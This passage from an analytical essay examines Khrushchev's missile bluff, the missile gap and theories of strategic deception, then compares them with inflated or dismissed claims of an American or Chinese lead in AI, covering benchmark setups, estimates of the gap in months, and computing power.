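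That figure implies an existing force of at most about 66 launchers, probably including some on submarines. Adding 40 to the 38 ICBM launchers of mid-1962 would have doubled the force. The gain is much smaller if bombers are included. Lebow and Stein (1995), in *Deterrence and the Cold War*, report a CIA estimate that the Soviets could attack the United States with at most 350 nuclear weapons in total. The missiles in Cuba would have added fewer than 60 to that total, about a sixth, while the Americans had 3,500. The missiles could therefore have repaired Khrushchev's image more than his military position. Kennedy later said that they would have appeared to change the balance of power, and that "appearances contribute to reality".

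Soviet officials told Lebow and Stein that the American build-up, the missiles in Turkey and the claims of nuclear superiority had made Soviet leaders increasingly insecure. Lebow and Stein conclude that Khrushchev worried Kennedy would use his advantage to extract political concessions. This testimony is good evidence that the public claims mattered to people in Moscow. But the officials were speaking about thirty years later, when it was convenient to blame American behaviour, and they also named the build-up and the missiles in Turkey, which would have existed without Gilpatric's speech.

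### The case for other causes

Khrushchev always said he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba. He told the Supreme Soviet in December 1962 that the "few score" rockets had been purely defensive, according to The Press. For years most Americans treated this as an excuse, because a promise not to invade was the only concession he could show in public.

It became more believable when the American government released its records. The first files on Operation Mongoose, a covert programme begun in November 1961 to overthrow Castro, became public in January 1989, according to Thomas Blanton's introduction to a special issue of the Cold War International History Project's *Bulletin*. One Pentagon paper of July 1962 listed using a provocation as the pretext for an invasion as an option. After seeing such documents, McNamara told a conference in Moscow that, had he been a Cuban leader, "I think I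 might have expected a U.S. invasion."

The July paper came too late to influence Khrushchev's decision, and he did not know the details of Mongoose. But he knew about the Bay of Pigs, the American sanctions and the large military exercises in the Caribbean. In one exercise, American forces practised removing a dictator called Ortsac, which is Castro spelled backwards. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, says that Khrushchev believed in the threat of invasion more strongly than his own intelligence analysts did. But according to the CIA study, Moscow had worked to persuade Castro that an invasion was coming, and did not seem to expect one itself in late August 1962.

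Khrushchev resented the American missiles in Turkey and saw them as a precedent for putting his own in Cuba. The United States had sent fifteen Jupiter missiles to Turkey, and other missiles to Italy and Britain, to reassure its allies after Sputnik. The first Turkish site went into service in March 1962, shortly before he made his decision. The Jupiters were obsolete and added little to American strength, but he took them as a personal insult. He spoke of throwing a hedgehog down Uncle Sam's trousers, and reasoned that Kennedy could live with missiles next door if he had to do the same.

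Berlin is a weaker explanation for the missiles in Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers thought at first that Khrushchev wanted to trade them for the city, and the CIA study ranks Berlin as the most important of the specific disputes in which he hoped to gain. Morgan says historians have almost abandoned this explanation because nobody has made a persuasive case for it and Khrushchev did not raise Berlin during the crisis.

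Khrushchev also knew, without Gilpatric's speech, that the ICBM programme was going badly. His advisers had warned him that the Soviet Union would need years to match the Americans in either technology or numbers. In the 1963 estimate, the agencies concluded that the Soviets had interrupted the deployment of new ICBMs in the summer and autumn of 1962, probably because they had to modify the SS-7 and could not get the SS-8 to work properly. Missiles in Cuba would help to make up for the shortage of ICBMs whether or not the Americans had ever mentioned it.

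Morgan puts the defence of Cuba and the missile imbalance first among Khrushchev's motives for sending missiles to Cuba, but doubts that either was enough by itself. He says that Khrushchev lost a useful means of intimidation when the missile-gap myth ended, at a time when he badly needed a success. Morgan misdates Gilpatric's speech to October 1962, which would put it after the missiles had gone to Cuba, but the error does not affect his argument.

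### How to tell the causes apart

Much of the evidence for the first case shows that Khrushchev wanted to correct a weakness, but not that its public exposure made him act. He had been weak in ICBMs since he began boasting about them, yet he had not sent missiles overseas before Cuba. Exposure seems a plausible reason for the change, because while the bluff worked he could enjoy some of the benefits of a large force without building one. But Castro had also only recently become a close ally, and before that Khrushchev had nowhere to put medium-range missiles that could reach the United States.

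The timing of Khrushchev's decision, about half a year after Gilpatric's speech, fits several explanations. In between, the Jupiters became operational, Mongoose began, and Kennedy said in March that the United States might use nuclear weapons first in some circumstances. The CIA study argues that Kennedy's remark worried Khrushchev more than a possible attack on Cuba. McNamara's June announcement that American forces would aim at military targets rather than cities is often listed as a provocation, but it came after the decision.

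Khrushchev's choice of weapons suggests that he was thinking about both the defense of Cuba and the overall nuclear balance. He sent short-range tactical nuclear weapons, which were useful mainly against an invading army and which Americans learned about only in 1992. He also planned to install missiles with a range of 2,200 nautical miles, although he could have threatened several American cities, and so discouraged an invasion, with fewer missiles and shorter ranges.

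The best evidence would be a record of what Soviet leaders said to one another between October 1961 and the decision to put missiles in Cuba. If the exposure of their bluff influenced that decision, the record should show them discussing what the Americans now knew or complaining that their threats no longer worked. If they talked only about Castro's survival or delays in the ICBM programme, the speech probably mattered little. A plan to reveal the missiles once they were ready would fit either explanation, since secret missiles could neither deter an invasion nor restore Khrushchev's prestige.

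Some records of this kind exist. The Russian historian Aleksandr Fursenko and his Canadian colleague Timothy Naftali gained access to a usually closed Kremlin archive and wrote a history of the crisis from Moscow's side, using notes that an aide, Vladimir Malin, took at meetings of the Soviet leadership. By Blanton's account, the notes show that Khrushchev began to retreat almost as soon as Kennedy had spoken on 22 October. He turned back ships that were still on their way and forbade his commanders in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. This is strong evidence that he did not want a war, but it does not explain why he began the venture.

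The released documents also include Khrushchev's explanation of his motives to the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, on 30 October 1962. He gave it unusually soon after the event, but he had already agreed two days earlier to withdraw the missiles, and he was speaking to an ally whose confidence he needed to keep. He therefore had good reason to present the American promise not to invade Cuba as his original aim. Notes from before the decision to deploy the missiles deserve more weight.

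Gilpatric's speech probably strengthened a motive that Khrushchev already had, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it caused the Cuban crisis. The speech did not persuade him that Kennedy would resist. According to the CIA study, American restraint at the Bay of Pigs, over the Berlin Wall and in Laos encouraged him, and he expected the United States to accept the missiles. Lebow and Stein write that he was confident that even his small nuclear force would deter Kennedy from going to war.

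### The Soviet build-up

By October 1963 the Soviets had 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers, about 20 of them in silos, plus roughly 15 at the Tyuratam test range. The agencies had found 18 complexes with some 220 launchers, finished or under construction.

Soviet planners must have decided on most of this force before Gilpatric spoke. They had begun all 18 complexes before December 1961, and they could hardly have chosen remote sites, designed bases and moved in construction crews in the six weeks after his speech. American satellites had already photographed several that summer. The speech may have affected the final size of the programme, since the Soviets could have added launchers to existing complexes later. But construction paused in 1962, when it should have accelerated if the speech had frightened Khrushchev into a crash effort.

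It is harder to say how much the speech contributed to the much larger build-up later in the decade. In 1963 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 250 to 350 launchers by mid-1965 and 400 to 700 by mid-1969. They saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match American numbers. According to Lebow and Stein, by the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had enough ICBMs to destroy about half of the American population and industry.

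Lebow and Stein say that Khrushchev authorised this build-up before the Cuban crisis. The crisis increased support for it and later helped his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, justify the cost. American claims of superiority could still have influenced the plans in the year between the speech and the crisis. The speech, the growing American force and the humiliation in Cuba all gave Soviet leaders reasons to build more missiles, but a government with only four ICBM launchers would have wanted more in any case.

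### The American build-up

The Americans also kept building. In early 1961, when Kennedy still feared a missile gap, he had tripled the rate of Polaris submarine construction and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. He did not reverse these decisions when the gap disappeared. In November 1961 officials set a target of 1,200 ICBMs, which fell to 1,000 in 1963.

McNamara explained in 1967 that the programme had been a "hedge", because the Soviets had the factories to build many missiles and might decide to use them. This concern was reasonable, given how little the agencies knew about Soviet plans. But a thousand missiles was more than the agencies' highest forecast of the Soviet force, even for 1969, and the United States also had bombers and submarines. Alain Enthoven, one of McNamara's analysts, pointed out that the Soviet Union had relatively few large cities, so additional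 weapons soon added little to the threat of retaliation.

Much of the difference was political, since officials thought Congress would not tolerate fewer than 1,200. According to Weapons and Warfare, Kennedy admitted early in 1962 that he was responding to pressure from Congress, which he did not think could be "rationally defended".

Kennedy also gave way on nuclear testing. After the Soviet tests, he authorised preparations for American tests in the atmosphere, which the United States resumed in 1962. In 1963 the two countries signed a treaty that banned atmospheric tests.

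Khrushchev was partly responsible for the size of the force he now faced. Lebow and Stein call his nuclear threats and false claims of superiority the catalyst for Kennedy's decision to expand the American programme. Kaysen, the White House aide who had questioned the missile target in 1961, also worried that it would encourage the Soviets to build more.

In 1959 Secretary of Defense McElroy told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many ICBMs as the United States. By the summer of 1965, the Air Force had 800 Minutemen ready to fire, and a recent American article put the Soviet force at about 270 missiles, according to Papers Past's *Russia Is Satisfied With Its Missiles*. Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev the previous October, answered the article in a Moscow speech. He praised Soviet rockets' reliability and readiness for launch, and said, "we are satisfied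 with our rockets".

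## How scholars have explained the bluff and its exposure

Scholars began to explain Khrushchev's bluff within a few years of its collapse. The first treated it as a deliberate strategy of deception. Later scholars developed general theories about why rivals exaggerate, which claims to believe, and when a state should reveal what it secretly knows. These theories suggest that Khrushchev had good reasons to start bluffing and even better reasons to continue, but that the bluff probably did him more harm than good.

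### A strategy of deception

Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush published their study through RAND in 1965 and as a book the next year. They argued that using nuclear weapons politically, without firing them, is "a highly subjective undertaking" that depends less on the weapons than on what each side believes about them. A leader who could change his rivals' beliefs might therefore get some of the benefits of a large missile force without paying for one. In their account, Khrushchev made deliberately false claims to win concessions from the West in this way.

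The historian Carroll Quigley attacked this argument in a newspaper review, *Some Inadequate Nuclear War Assumptions* (1966). He wrote that Americans believed in the missile gap because Soviet space flights had shown that the Soviets had more powerful rockets, not because of anything Khrushchev said. He also thought the Soviet claims were normal, because every government exaggerates where it is weak to deter its enemies and reassure its own people. He considered American claims about SAC's bombers and NATO's ground forces just as extreme.

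Quigley was partly right about the source of the belief, since the American agencies based their estimates mainly on missile tests and their own assumptions. But some analysts also treated Khrushchev's statements about production as evidence. The Soviet claims were still false, but Quigley's second objection is a fair warning against treating exaggeration as a Soviet speciality. Murrow's advice to Kennedy's officials to avoid any suggestion of weakness, whatever the facts, supports that warning.

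Mihalka's *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (1982) used Horelick and Rush's evidence to argue for a longer pattern, in which the Soviets feigned strength when they were weak and parity when they were strong. Mihalka admitted that little evidence tied Soviet statements directly to a programme of deception, so he inferred the programme from what the Soviets said and built.

One of Mihalka's examples suggests that Soviet leaders already knew a frightening reputation could harm them but did not apply this lesson to missiles. In 1956, a year after the Bison flypast, they invited General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, to visit. They showed him only seven heavy bombers in the air and took his party to an obsolescent engine factory. Mihalka thinks they wanted to bring down the inflated American estimates of their bomber fleet.

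Mihalka was also puzzled that the Soviets had apparently built no dummy missiles. Their military writers recommended dummies, and fake launch sites would have supported Khrushchev's claims. Mihalka suggests that the Soviets may have thought the Americans could not photograph sites deep inside the Soviet Union, or that perhaps nobody passed the leaders' claims down to the people who would have built the dummies. The first explanation is hard to accept because the Soviets had tracked U-2 flights over their territory since 1956. The second is more likely, and it counts against the idea of a carefully organised conspiracy. Khrushchev and his marshals exaggerated in speeches, but there is little sign that anyone coordinated much beyond that.

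### What a rival can fake

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, offered a more general way to think about such claims in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) by distinguishing signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on an understanding between the two sides, such as a diplomatic note or a promise. A liar can send one as easily as an honest person. An index is something observers believe because they think it is inseparable from the capability or intention itself. For example, a missile that flies 3,500 nautical miles must have at least that range.

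Khrushchev's statements about missile production were signals, while his rocket flights were indices, but only of thrust, range and, to some extent, accuracy. The number of launch sites was the best index of the number of missiles, but the Americans could not count the sites until 1961.

A rival can also fake an index if he knows what the other side is watching, but this tends to be expensive. Mihalka quotes Ladislav Bittman, a former head of Czechoslovakia's disinformation section, on an operation that began in 1963 to mislead NATO about the Czechoslovak army. The general staff fed false information to newspapers and double agents, then had to pay for fake missile ramps and false troop movements to support it. Bittman also said successful disinformation needs a core of truth that the enemy can verify. Khrushchev had such a core in the R-7, but he did not pay for fake evidence to support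 the rest of his claims, so they were vulnerable once American satellites could search for launch sites.

### When to use up a secret

The American government could lose a secret source by using what it had learned. Axelrod (1979) analysed this problem in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, citing Jervis on indices. He considered spies, broken codes, double agents and new weapons. Using any of these may reveal it to the enemy, so its owner should wait until the stakes are high enough to justify the risk.

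Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, restated the model for secret weaknesses in computer systems. They call the chance that a secret asset survives being used its stealth (S), and the chance that it survives a period without being used its persistence (P). The owner chooses a threshold, T, and uses the asset whenever the current stakes, s, are at least that high. Its value is

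V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

where G(T) is the average gain when the owner uses it and w discounts future gains. In their example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9 and P is 0.8. If S is only 0.1, the owner does best to wait for stakes of 3 or more. If S is 0.8, using the asset does not make its loss any more likely, so the owner should use it every time.

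In October 1961 the United States knew that the Soviets had few ICBMs, and it had several reasons to say so soon. The stakes were high because of Berlin. The knowledge would lose value if the administration kept it back, since the Soviets were building real missiles and a columnist had already reported the lower estimate. Using it also carried little risk to the satellites, because Gilpatric did not mention them and the Soviets could not move a half-built missile base or stop satellites from passing overhead.

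Speaking out was riskier for Eisenhower than for Kennedy, because he might have had to stop the U-2 flights. It would also have achieved less, because his photographs could not settle the argument over the missile gap. By Axelrod's reasoning, Eisenhower could have been right to protect his source in 1959 and Kennedy could have been right to let Gilpatric speak in 1961.

Axelrod also argued that better observation may increase the scope for deception. For example, a government could come to trust its cameras, and a rival could then build decoys for them to photograph. In this case, better observation reduced the scope for deception, probably because the Soviets had relied on words.

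### Why rivals misstate their strength

Axelrod's model concerns a state that already has a secret. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states with secrets do not share them. War harms both sides, so two states that agreed on its likely result could usually find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Each could make agreement easier by revealing its strength and how much it was willing to risk. But each also wants a settlement that favors it, so it has a reason to exaggerate. It may also have a reason to hide its forces if revealing them would make them easier to attack.

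Fearon imagines two states dividing $100, with war costing each $20. If both are certain of victory, each expects to gain $80 by fighting. No division of $100 can give both that much, so they fight. The same numbers can show what a successful bluff might be worth. If both sides think they have an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from war and will not settle for less. If a bluff convinces one side that its chance is only 30 per cent, that side expects just $10 from war and might settle for that.

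Khrushchev had both of Fearon's reasons to mislead. He exaggerated the number of his missiles to gain influence, and he hid the launch sites because they were few and vulnerable. A Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles would also have had good reason to hide them, so American analysts could learn almost nothing from the secrecy itself.

Fearon also explains why rational opponents should discount such claims. If they made smaller demands whenever a state said it was strong, every state would say so, and opponents would learn nothing from the claim. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A signal is informative only if a weaker state would be reluctant to send it. Fearon's examples of such signals are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break.

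By this reasoning, the Americans should have ignored Khrushchev's claims of mass production, but some did not. The claims were plausible because the missile tests were real and the estimators already expected a large programme. Fearon notes that cheap talk can matter in some kinds of bargaining, and that a state may build a reputation if it deals with the same rival often enough. The Soviets had a good record here, since their first ICBM announcement had been true.

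Fearon's example is less useful for Berlin, because a nuclear war would have hurt either side far more than losing the dispute over the city. If war costs each state $200 in a dispute over $100, even a state that is sure to win would do better to give up the whole $100 than to fight. The exact balance of missiles then matters much less than which side seems more willing to risk war. This supports Quigley, who criticized Horelick and Rush for paying too much attention to superiority when neither side could accept a nuclear war.

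### What to conceal and what to reveal

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied military capabilities that work only while they are secret. A state must reveal such a capability to impress others with it, but doing so may help a rival find a countermeasure. They argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it, and if they doubt that the rival can counter it. Most earlier writers, they say, had emphasised that states have few incentives to reveal these capabilities.

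The two American sources of 1961, the Corona satellites and the spy Penkovsky, differed in how easily the United States could replace them and how easily the Soviets could counter them. The United States could launch another satellite if it lost one, and the Soviets probably could not hide large construction sites from all of them. Penkovsky was irreplaceable, and the Soviets could arrest him. The theory therefore suggests that the Americans could be fairly open about the satellites but had to protect the spy. In fact they were more cautious, and showed the photographs only to allies. They could be this cautious because the Soviets already knew that Gilpatric's conclusion was true.

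The theory fits Khrushchev less well because he was hiding a weakness. Revealing his missiles would have disproved his claim.

### A small model of the bluff

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that Khrushchev gains 10 if his bluff is believed and loses 20 if it is exposed, and that the chance of exposure is q. If he makes no claim, he gains and loses nothing. If he bluffs, his expected gain is 10(1 − q) and his expected loss is 20q. The gain is larger than the loss when q is below one third, so in that case bluffing is better than making no claim.

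| Chance of exposure, q | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 2 | +7 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 18 | −17 |

Better reconnaissance could raise q, the chance of public exposure, from 0.1 to 0.9 and turn a worthwhile bluff into a very bad one. But to expose the bluff publicly, the Americans have to discover the truth and then decide to announce it. If they have a 90 per cent chance of discovering it but only a 30 per cent chance of then announcing it, q is 0.27 and the bluff is still worthwhile. This calculation slightly overstates the bluff's value to Khrushchev, since American leaders who privately knew the truth would no longer fear his missiles, although he could still frighten the public and America's allies.

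Khrushchev could also lower q by being vague, since a photograph could not disprove a claim that gave no number. Mihalka, drawing on Horelick and Rush, quotes a 1960 Soviet reply to Allen Dulles that compared his attempts to count Soviet rockets to "counting crows on the fence" and put the number of rockets at "Enough!"

### Why Khrushchev kept bluffing

Before Khrushchev made his first missile claim, he knew from the U-2 flights that the Americans were watching. He could track the planes, but he could not see their photographs or know what analysts concluded from them. He had some reason to think they had found little, since the flights were rare, Eisenhower never publicly contradicted him with evidence, and American politicians kept warning of a missile gap. The risk of exposure may even have seemed to fall when the flights stopped in May 1960, because the Americans disguised the satellites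 that replaced them.

He also had a reason to continue even if he expected exposure. In the model, he can avoid all risk by making no claim. That was true in the summer of 1957 but not in 1960, when he had already made dozens of claims. If he fell silent, he would lose the benefits of new boasts, but the Americans could still expose the old ones. Suppose that q is now 0.9 and that silence brings him no benefit. His expected result is −17 if he keeps bluffing, −18 if he goes quiet and a certain −20 if he confesses, so bluffing is still his best choice by a small margin.

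If new boasts would make exposure more humiliating, raising the loss from 20 to 22, continuing to boast yields −18.8 and silence becomes slightly better. When q is only 0.1, the same increase hardly matters. Khrushchev should therefore have toned down his claims as the danger of exposure grew, without withdrawing them. He did roughly this after May 1960, when, Mihalka finds, he talked more about the catastrophe of nuclear war and the strength of Soviet air defences. But at the United Nations that September he still claimed to be ahead in ICBMs.

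The model leaves out Khrushchev's audience at home. He had used the missile claims to justify cutting the army, and Quigley lists other demands on Soviet resources, from food and housing to the space programme. The claims could reassure citizens and soldiers whether or not Washington believed them. If their belief added another 5 to his payoff until the bluff was publicly exposed, bluffing would benefit him until q reached about 0.43.

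Khrushchev could also hope that his claims would come true before anyone disproved them. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent each year, a bluff has about a 66 per cent chance of lasting four years. By mid-1963 the Soviet Union had 91 launchers, so a claim of serial production would no longer have been a bluff. The claim to be several years ahead was unlikely to come true, because the Americans were building missiles faster.

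### Did the bluff pay?

Khrushchev won no concession from the West on Berlin. Western troops stayed, and he dropped two deadlines. Horelick and Rush blame the "adverse strategic balance" for this failure. They argue that because the Soviets could not accept war, they could not take even a first step that might lead to one. Quigley replies that the Americans could not accept nuclear war either, which left local circumstances to decide the outcome. His example is the Berlin airlift of 1948 and 1949, when American aircraft supplied the city during a Soviet blockade. But the blockade ended before the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb, so there was no nuclear stalemate at the time. His general point is stronger, because even a real missile lead might not have won Berlin for Khrushchev if Kennedy was willing to risk war for it.

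The bluff also encouraged the United States to build more missiles. Mihalka compares it with Nazi Germany's exaggeration of its forces in the 1930s, which worked to Germany's advantage. When the Germans realised that inflated figures in the British press were pushing Britain to rearm, they began to suggest that they were only keeping pace with the British. Mihalka argues that a deception must also "prevent a response which defeats the policy in the long run"; Khrushchev had no safeguard against such a response. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, a later study of what to reveal to rivals, points out that a state can benefit by provoking them to spend money on countermeasures. But the Americans spent theirs on Minuteman and Polaris missiles, which left the Soviet Union in more danger.

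Kennedy sped up both programmes in early 1961, months before Gilpatric's speech. Much of the damage therefore came from the bluff's success, but the model includes only the damage from exposure. Suppose the American response takes away 5 of the 10 that Khrushchev gains from being believed. The bluff is then worthwhile only if q is below 0.2. If the response takes away 10 or more, the bluff is never worthwhile, even if nobody exposes it.

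The best argument for the bluff is that it deterred an American attack for four years at almost no cost. A real force would have cost 30 billion roubles, by the figure Khrushchev had given Harriman. Speeches cost far less, and they served as cover while his ICBMs were few and exposed. Some evidence also suggests that the true figures made Americans more willing to consider an attack. Nitze urged serious consideration of a first strike in October 1961, after the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate.

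But Kennedy did not attack. Even after the Americans knew how few ICBMs the Soviets had, the remaining Soviet weapons were enough to deter them through the Berlin and then the Cuban crisis. A similar force would very probably have deterred Eisenhower too, as Khrushchev believed. Still, the absence of an attack does not prove that the danger was small, and Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that rationalist theories like Fearon's imply substantial limits on what anyone can know about war.

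It is also hard to say how much of the American build-up to blame on Khrushchev's boasts. Sputnik alone would have alarmed Congress, Minuteman and Polaris were under way before Kennedy took office, and he kept the larger programme after the gap disappeared. If Quigley is right that Americans were reacting to the rockets and not the boasts, the bluff did Khrushchev less harm but also less good.

The bluff probably helped Khrushchev until 1960 and hurt him after that. In the early years it brought him prestige and helped him argue for a smaller army, while Eisenhower resisted calls for a much larger missile force. Then Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap, won, and expanded the American programmes. Khrushchev could instead have claimed only that he could destroy several American cities. That claim was close to the truth, would have deterred an attack about as well, and would have given Kennedy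 much less of a gap to campaign on.

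## How a claimed AI lead can be inflated or wrongly dismissed

Several writers have compared the AI competition between the United States and China to the missile gap. Most of them worry that Americans will again race to close a gap that does not exist. An AI lead is the margin by which one side's systems are more capable than its rivals', and people often express it in months. Because this margin is hard to measure, people can easily exaggerate a lead or dismiss a rival's real progress.

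### Warnings about imagined races

Warnings about talk of an AI race are older than today's AI systems. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of both talking about a race and running one, including developers cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. But they thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

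Haydn Belfield's 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?* compares fears of an AI race with the missile gap. It describes two groups of well-meaning experts who helped the United States sprint against an opponent that was not racing. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first, but Germany decided against a full programme in 1942. Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND feared a missile force that the Soviets had decided not to build. Belfield worried that AI experts would one day see an "AGI gap" and call for a similar sprint. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) He advised them to make sure they were really in a race, to be careful when others stressed secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily.

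Some of Belfield's history is doubtful. He dates the discovery that the Soviets had only four ICBMs to the estimate of 7 June 1961, but in that estimate the agencies still put the figure at 50 to 100 launchers. He also suggests that fear of the gap brought American ICBMs forward by about five years. It more plausibly increased their number, because the Minuteman and Polaris programmes were under way before Kennedy took office. Belfield does not claim that every race is imaginary, and he mentions that Americans once expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they tested one in 1949.

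The kind of advocacy he feared soon appeared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Belfield had imagined a sprint costing about $84 billion a year. Companies now spend far more than that without a government project. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cited a forecast that big technology firms would invest about $650 billion in AI that year. Fear of China can hardly explain most of this spending. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

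In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (October 2026), Vagle applied the comparison to a current dispute over whether the United States should deliberately slow, or "pace", its AI development. Vagle argued that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* covers essays by British experts who fear that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. The missile gap partly supports that fear, since an imaginary Soviet lead helped to produce a larger American one.

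### Stretching a real result

Khrushchev's bluff worked because his rockets did fly. A claimed AI lead can likewise start from a real test result, which people then treat as proof of something broader.

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the score. But that run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. A setup is the software around a model, which can determine what tools it has and how it keeps track of earlier steps.

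Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported that month in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's Astra was almost 9 points behind on the same setup, and appears 21 points ahead only if its score of 100 on the adapted setup is compared with Fable's 79. Both of Astra's scores are genuine, and the higher one may matter more to a customer who can use the adapted setup. But it cannot show which model is better unless the rival also gets a setup adapted to it.

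A system can also look like the leader because somebody picked a test on which it came first. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of coming first on any one test. Over ten independent tests, it has a 65 per cent chance of coming first at least once, and newspapers may report only that result. Real tests overlap, which lowers the chance, but there are far more than ten of them.

People can choose whole fields in the same way. A commentary in the Daily Caller (2025) said China was "winning" in the platforms that define the AI era, citing ByteDance in social media and SHEIN and Temu in online shopping. These companies' success is poor evidence about who has the best AI models. Brookings sees a split, with America leading in models that carry out tasks on their own and China leading in physical AI. In Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence*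 (2026), an analyst in Taiwan suggests that China may be ahead in AI for drone swarms, although the headline describes its military as behind overall. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks the right questions about any such claim: "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?"

### How many months?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ partly because they measure different things. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses general benchmark scores to compare the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) covers only cybersecurity. An article on American AI strategy in The Cipher Brief and an AI company official in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier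 of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* each give a figure for frontier models, the most capable ones. Parrack, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), thinks computing power matters more than any of these gaps.

| What the estimate compares | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and public closed models, general tests | About 3 months | Raschka |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
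| Chinese and American frontier models | 2–3 months | The Cipher Brief |
| Chinese and American frontier models | 6–9 months | Stanford FSI |
| Chinese and American computing power for AI | 1 to 9 | Parrack |

Raschka's figure compares the best open-weight model with the best closed ones, so it is not strictly a comparison of countries. The open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, and the closed leaders are American. But he put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed leaders, so China was about three months ahead among models that anyone can download.

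Neither Raschka nor Epoch AI counted unreleased models. The real gap is wider than the public one if American companies keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do, and narrower if Chinese companies wait longer.

Months are also an awkward unit for measuring a lead. One common method is to find when the leader first reached the follower's current score, but the answer depends on the leader's speed as well as the distance between them. If the leader gains one point a month, a follower who is six points behind is six months behind. If the leader speeds up to three points a month and the follower falls nine points behind, the gap soon shrinks to three months, even though the follower is further behind in capability.

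This may help explain how people on both sides can think they are losing ground. The Cipher Brief article says an American lead of more than a year has dwindled, and AEI cites a Stanford study that found China was rapidly closing the gap. Yet Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher who has studied Chinese military journals, told the Lawfare podcast that people in China worry that they are still behind and that the gap may be widening.

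Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Soviet missile launchers were also hard to count until the US could photograph them from satellites. Better cameras could solve that problem, but no single count could show which country leads in AI.

### Capability and deployment

In 1960 American analysts knew that the Soviet Union had a working ICBM, but they had almost no evidence of how many it had deployed. Judging a country's AI strength by its best model is as risky as judging Soviet missile strength by the existence of a working ICBM. A country also needs chips and electricity to run many copies of the model, and people and institutions that can use them.

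Computing power is the nearest equivalent to launchers, because it limits how much AI a country can use at once. If the two countries' models and chips were similar, Parrack's figure of nine to one would let the United States run about nine copies of a model for every one in China. The copies could do AI research or work in the economy and the armed forces. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. That could reduce the American advantage, but a single company with a ninth of the American total would still have as much computing power as all of China.

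Other measures of deployment favour China. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that China's advantage lies in deploying new technology at scale, and reports that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. Chan told the committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI". Factory robots and data centres cannot substitute for each other, so which country leads depends on what each wants AI to do.

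The same uncertainty affects military claims. An analyst argues in another Cipher Brief article that a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side uses AI better in its operations. That is plausible, but it does not show that China's armed forces do so. Bresnick found a good deal of concern about their ability to build and deploy AI systems, because they have trouble developing individual parts of the chain from finding a target to attacking it.

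### Who gains from a rival's lead

Khrushchev himself claimed a Soviet missile lead, but the Chinese government does not seem to have made a comparable claim about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In its latest five-year plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Much of the alarm about a Chinese lead comes from Americans, some of whom have used it to seek funding or oppose regulation. The Air Force and its suppliers gained from fear of a missile gap in a similar way.

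Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer also reports that Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

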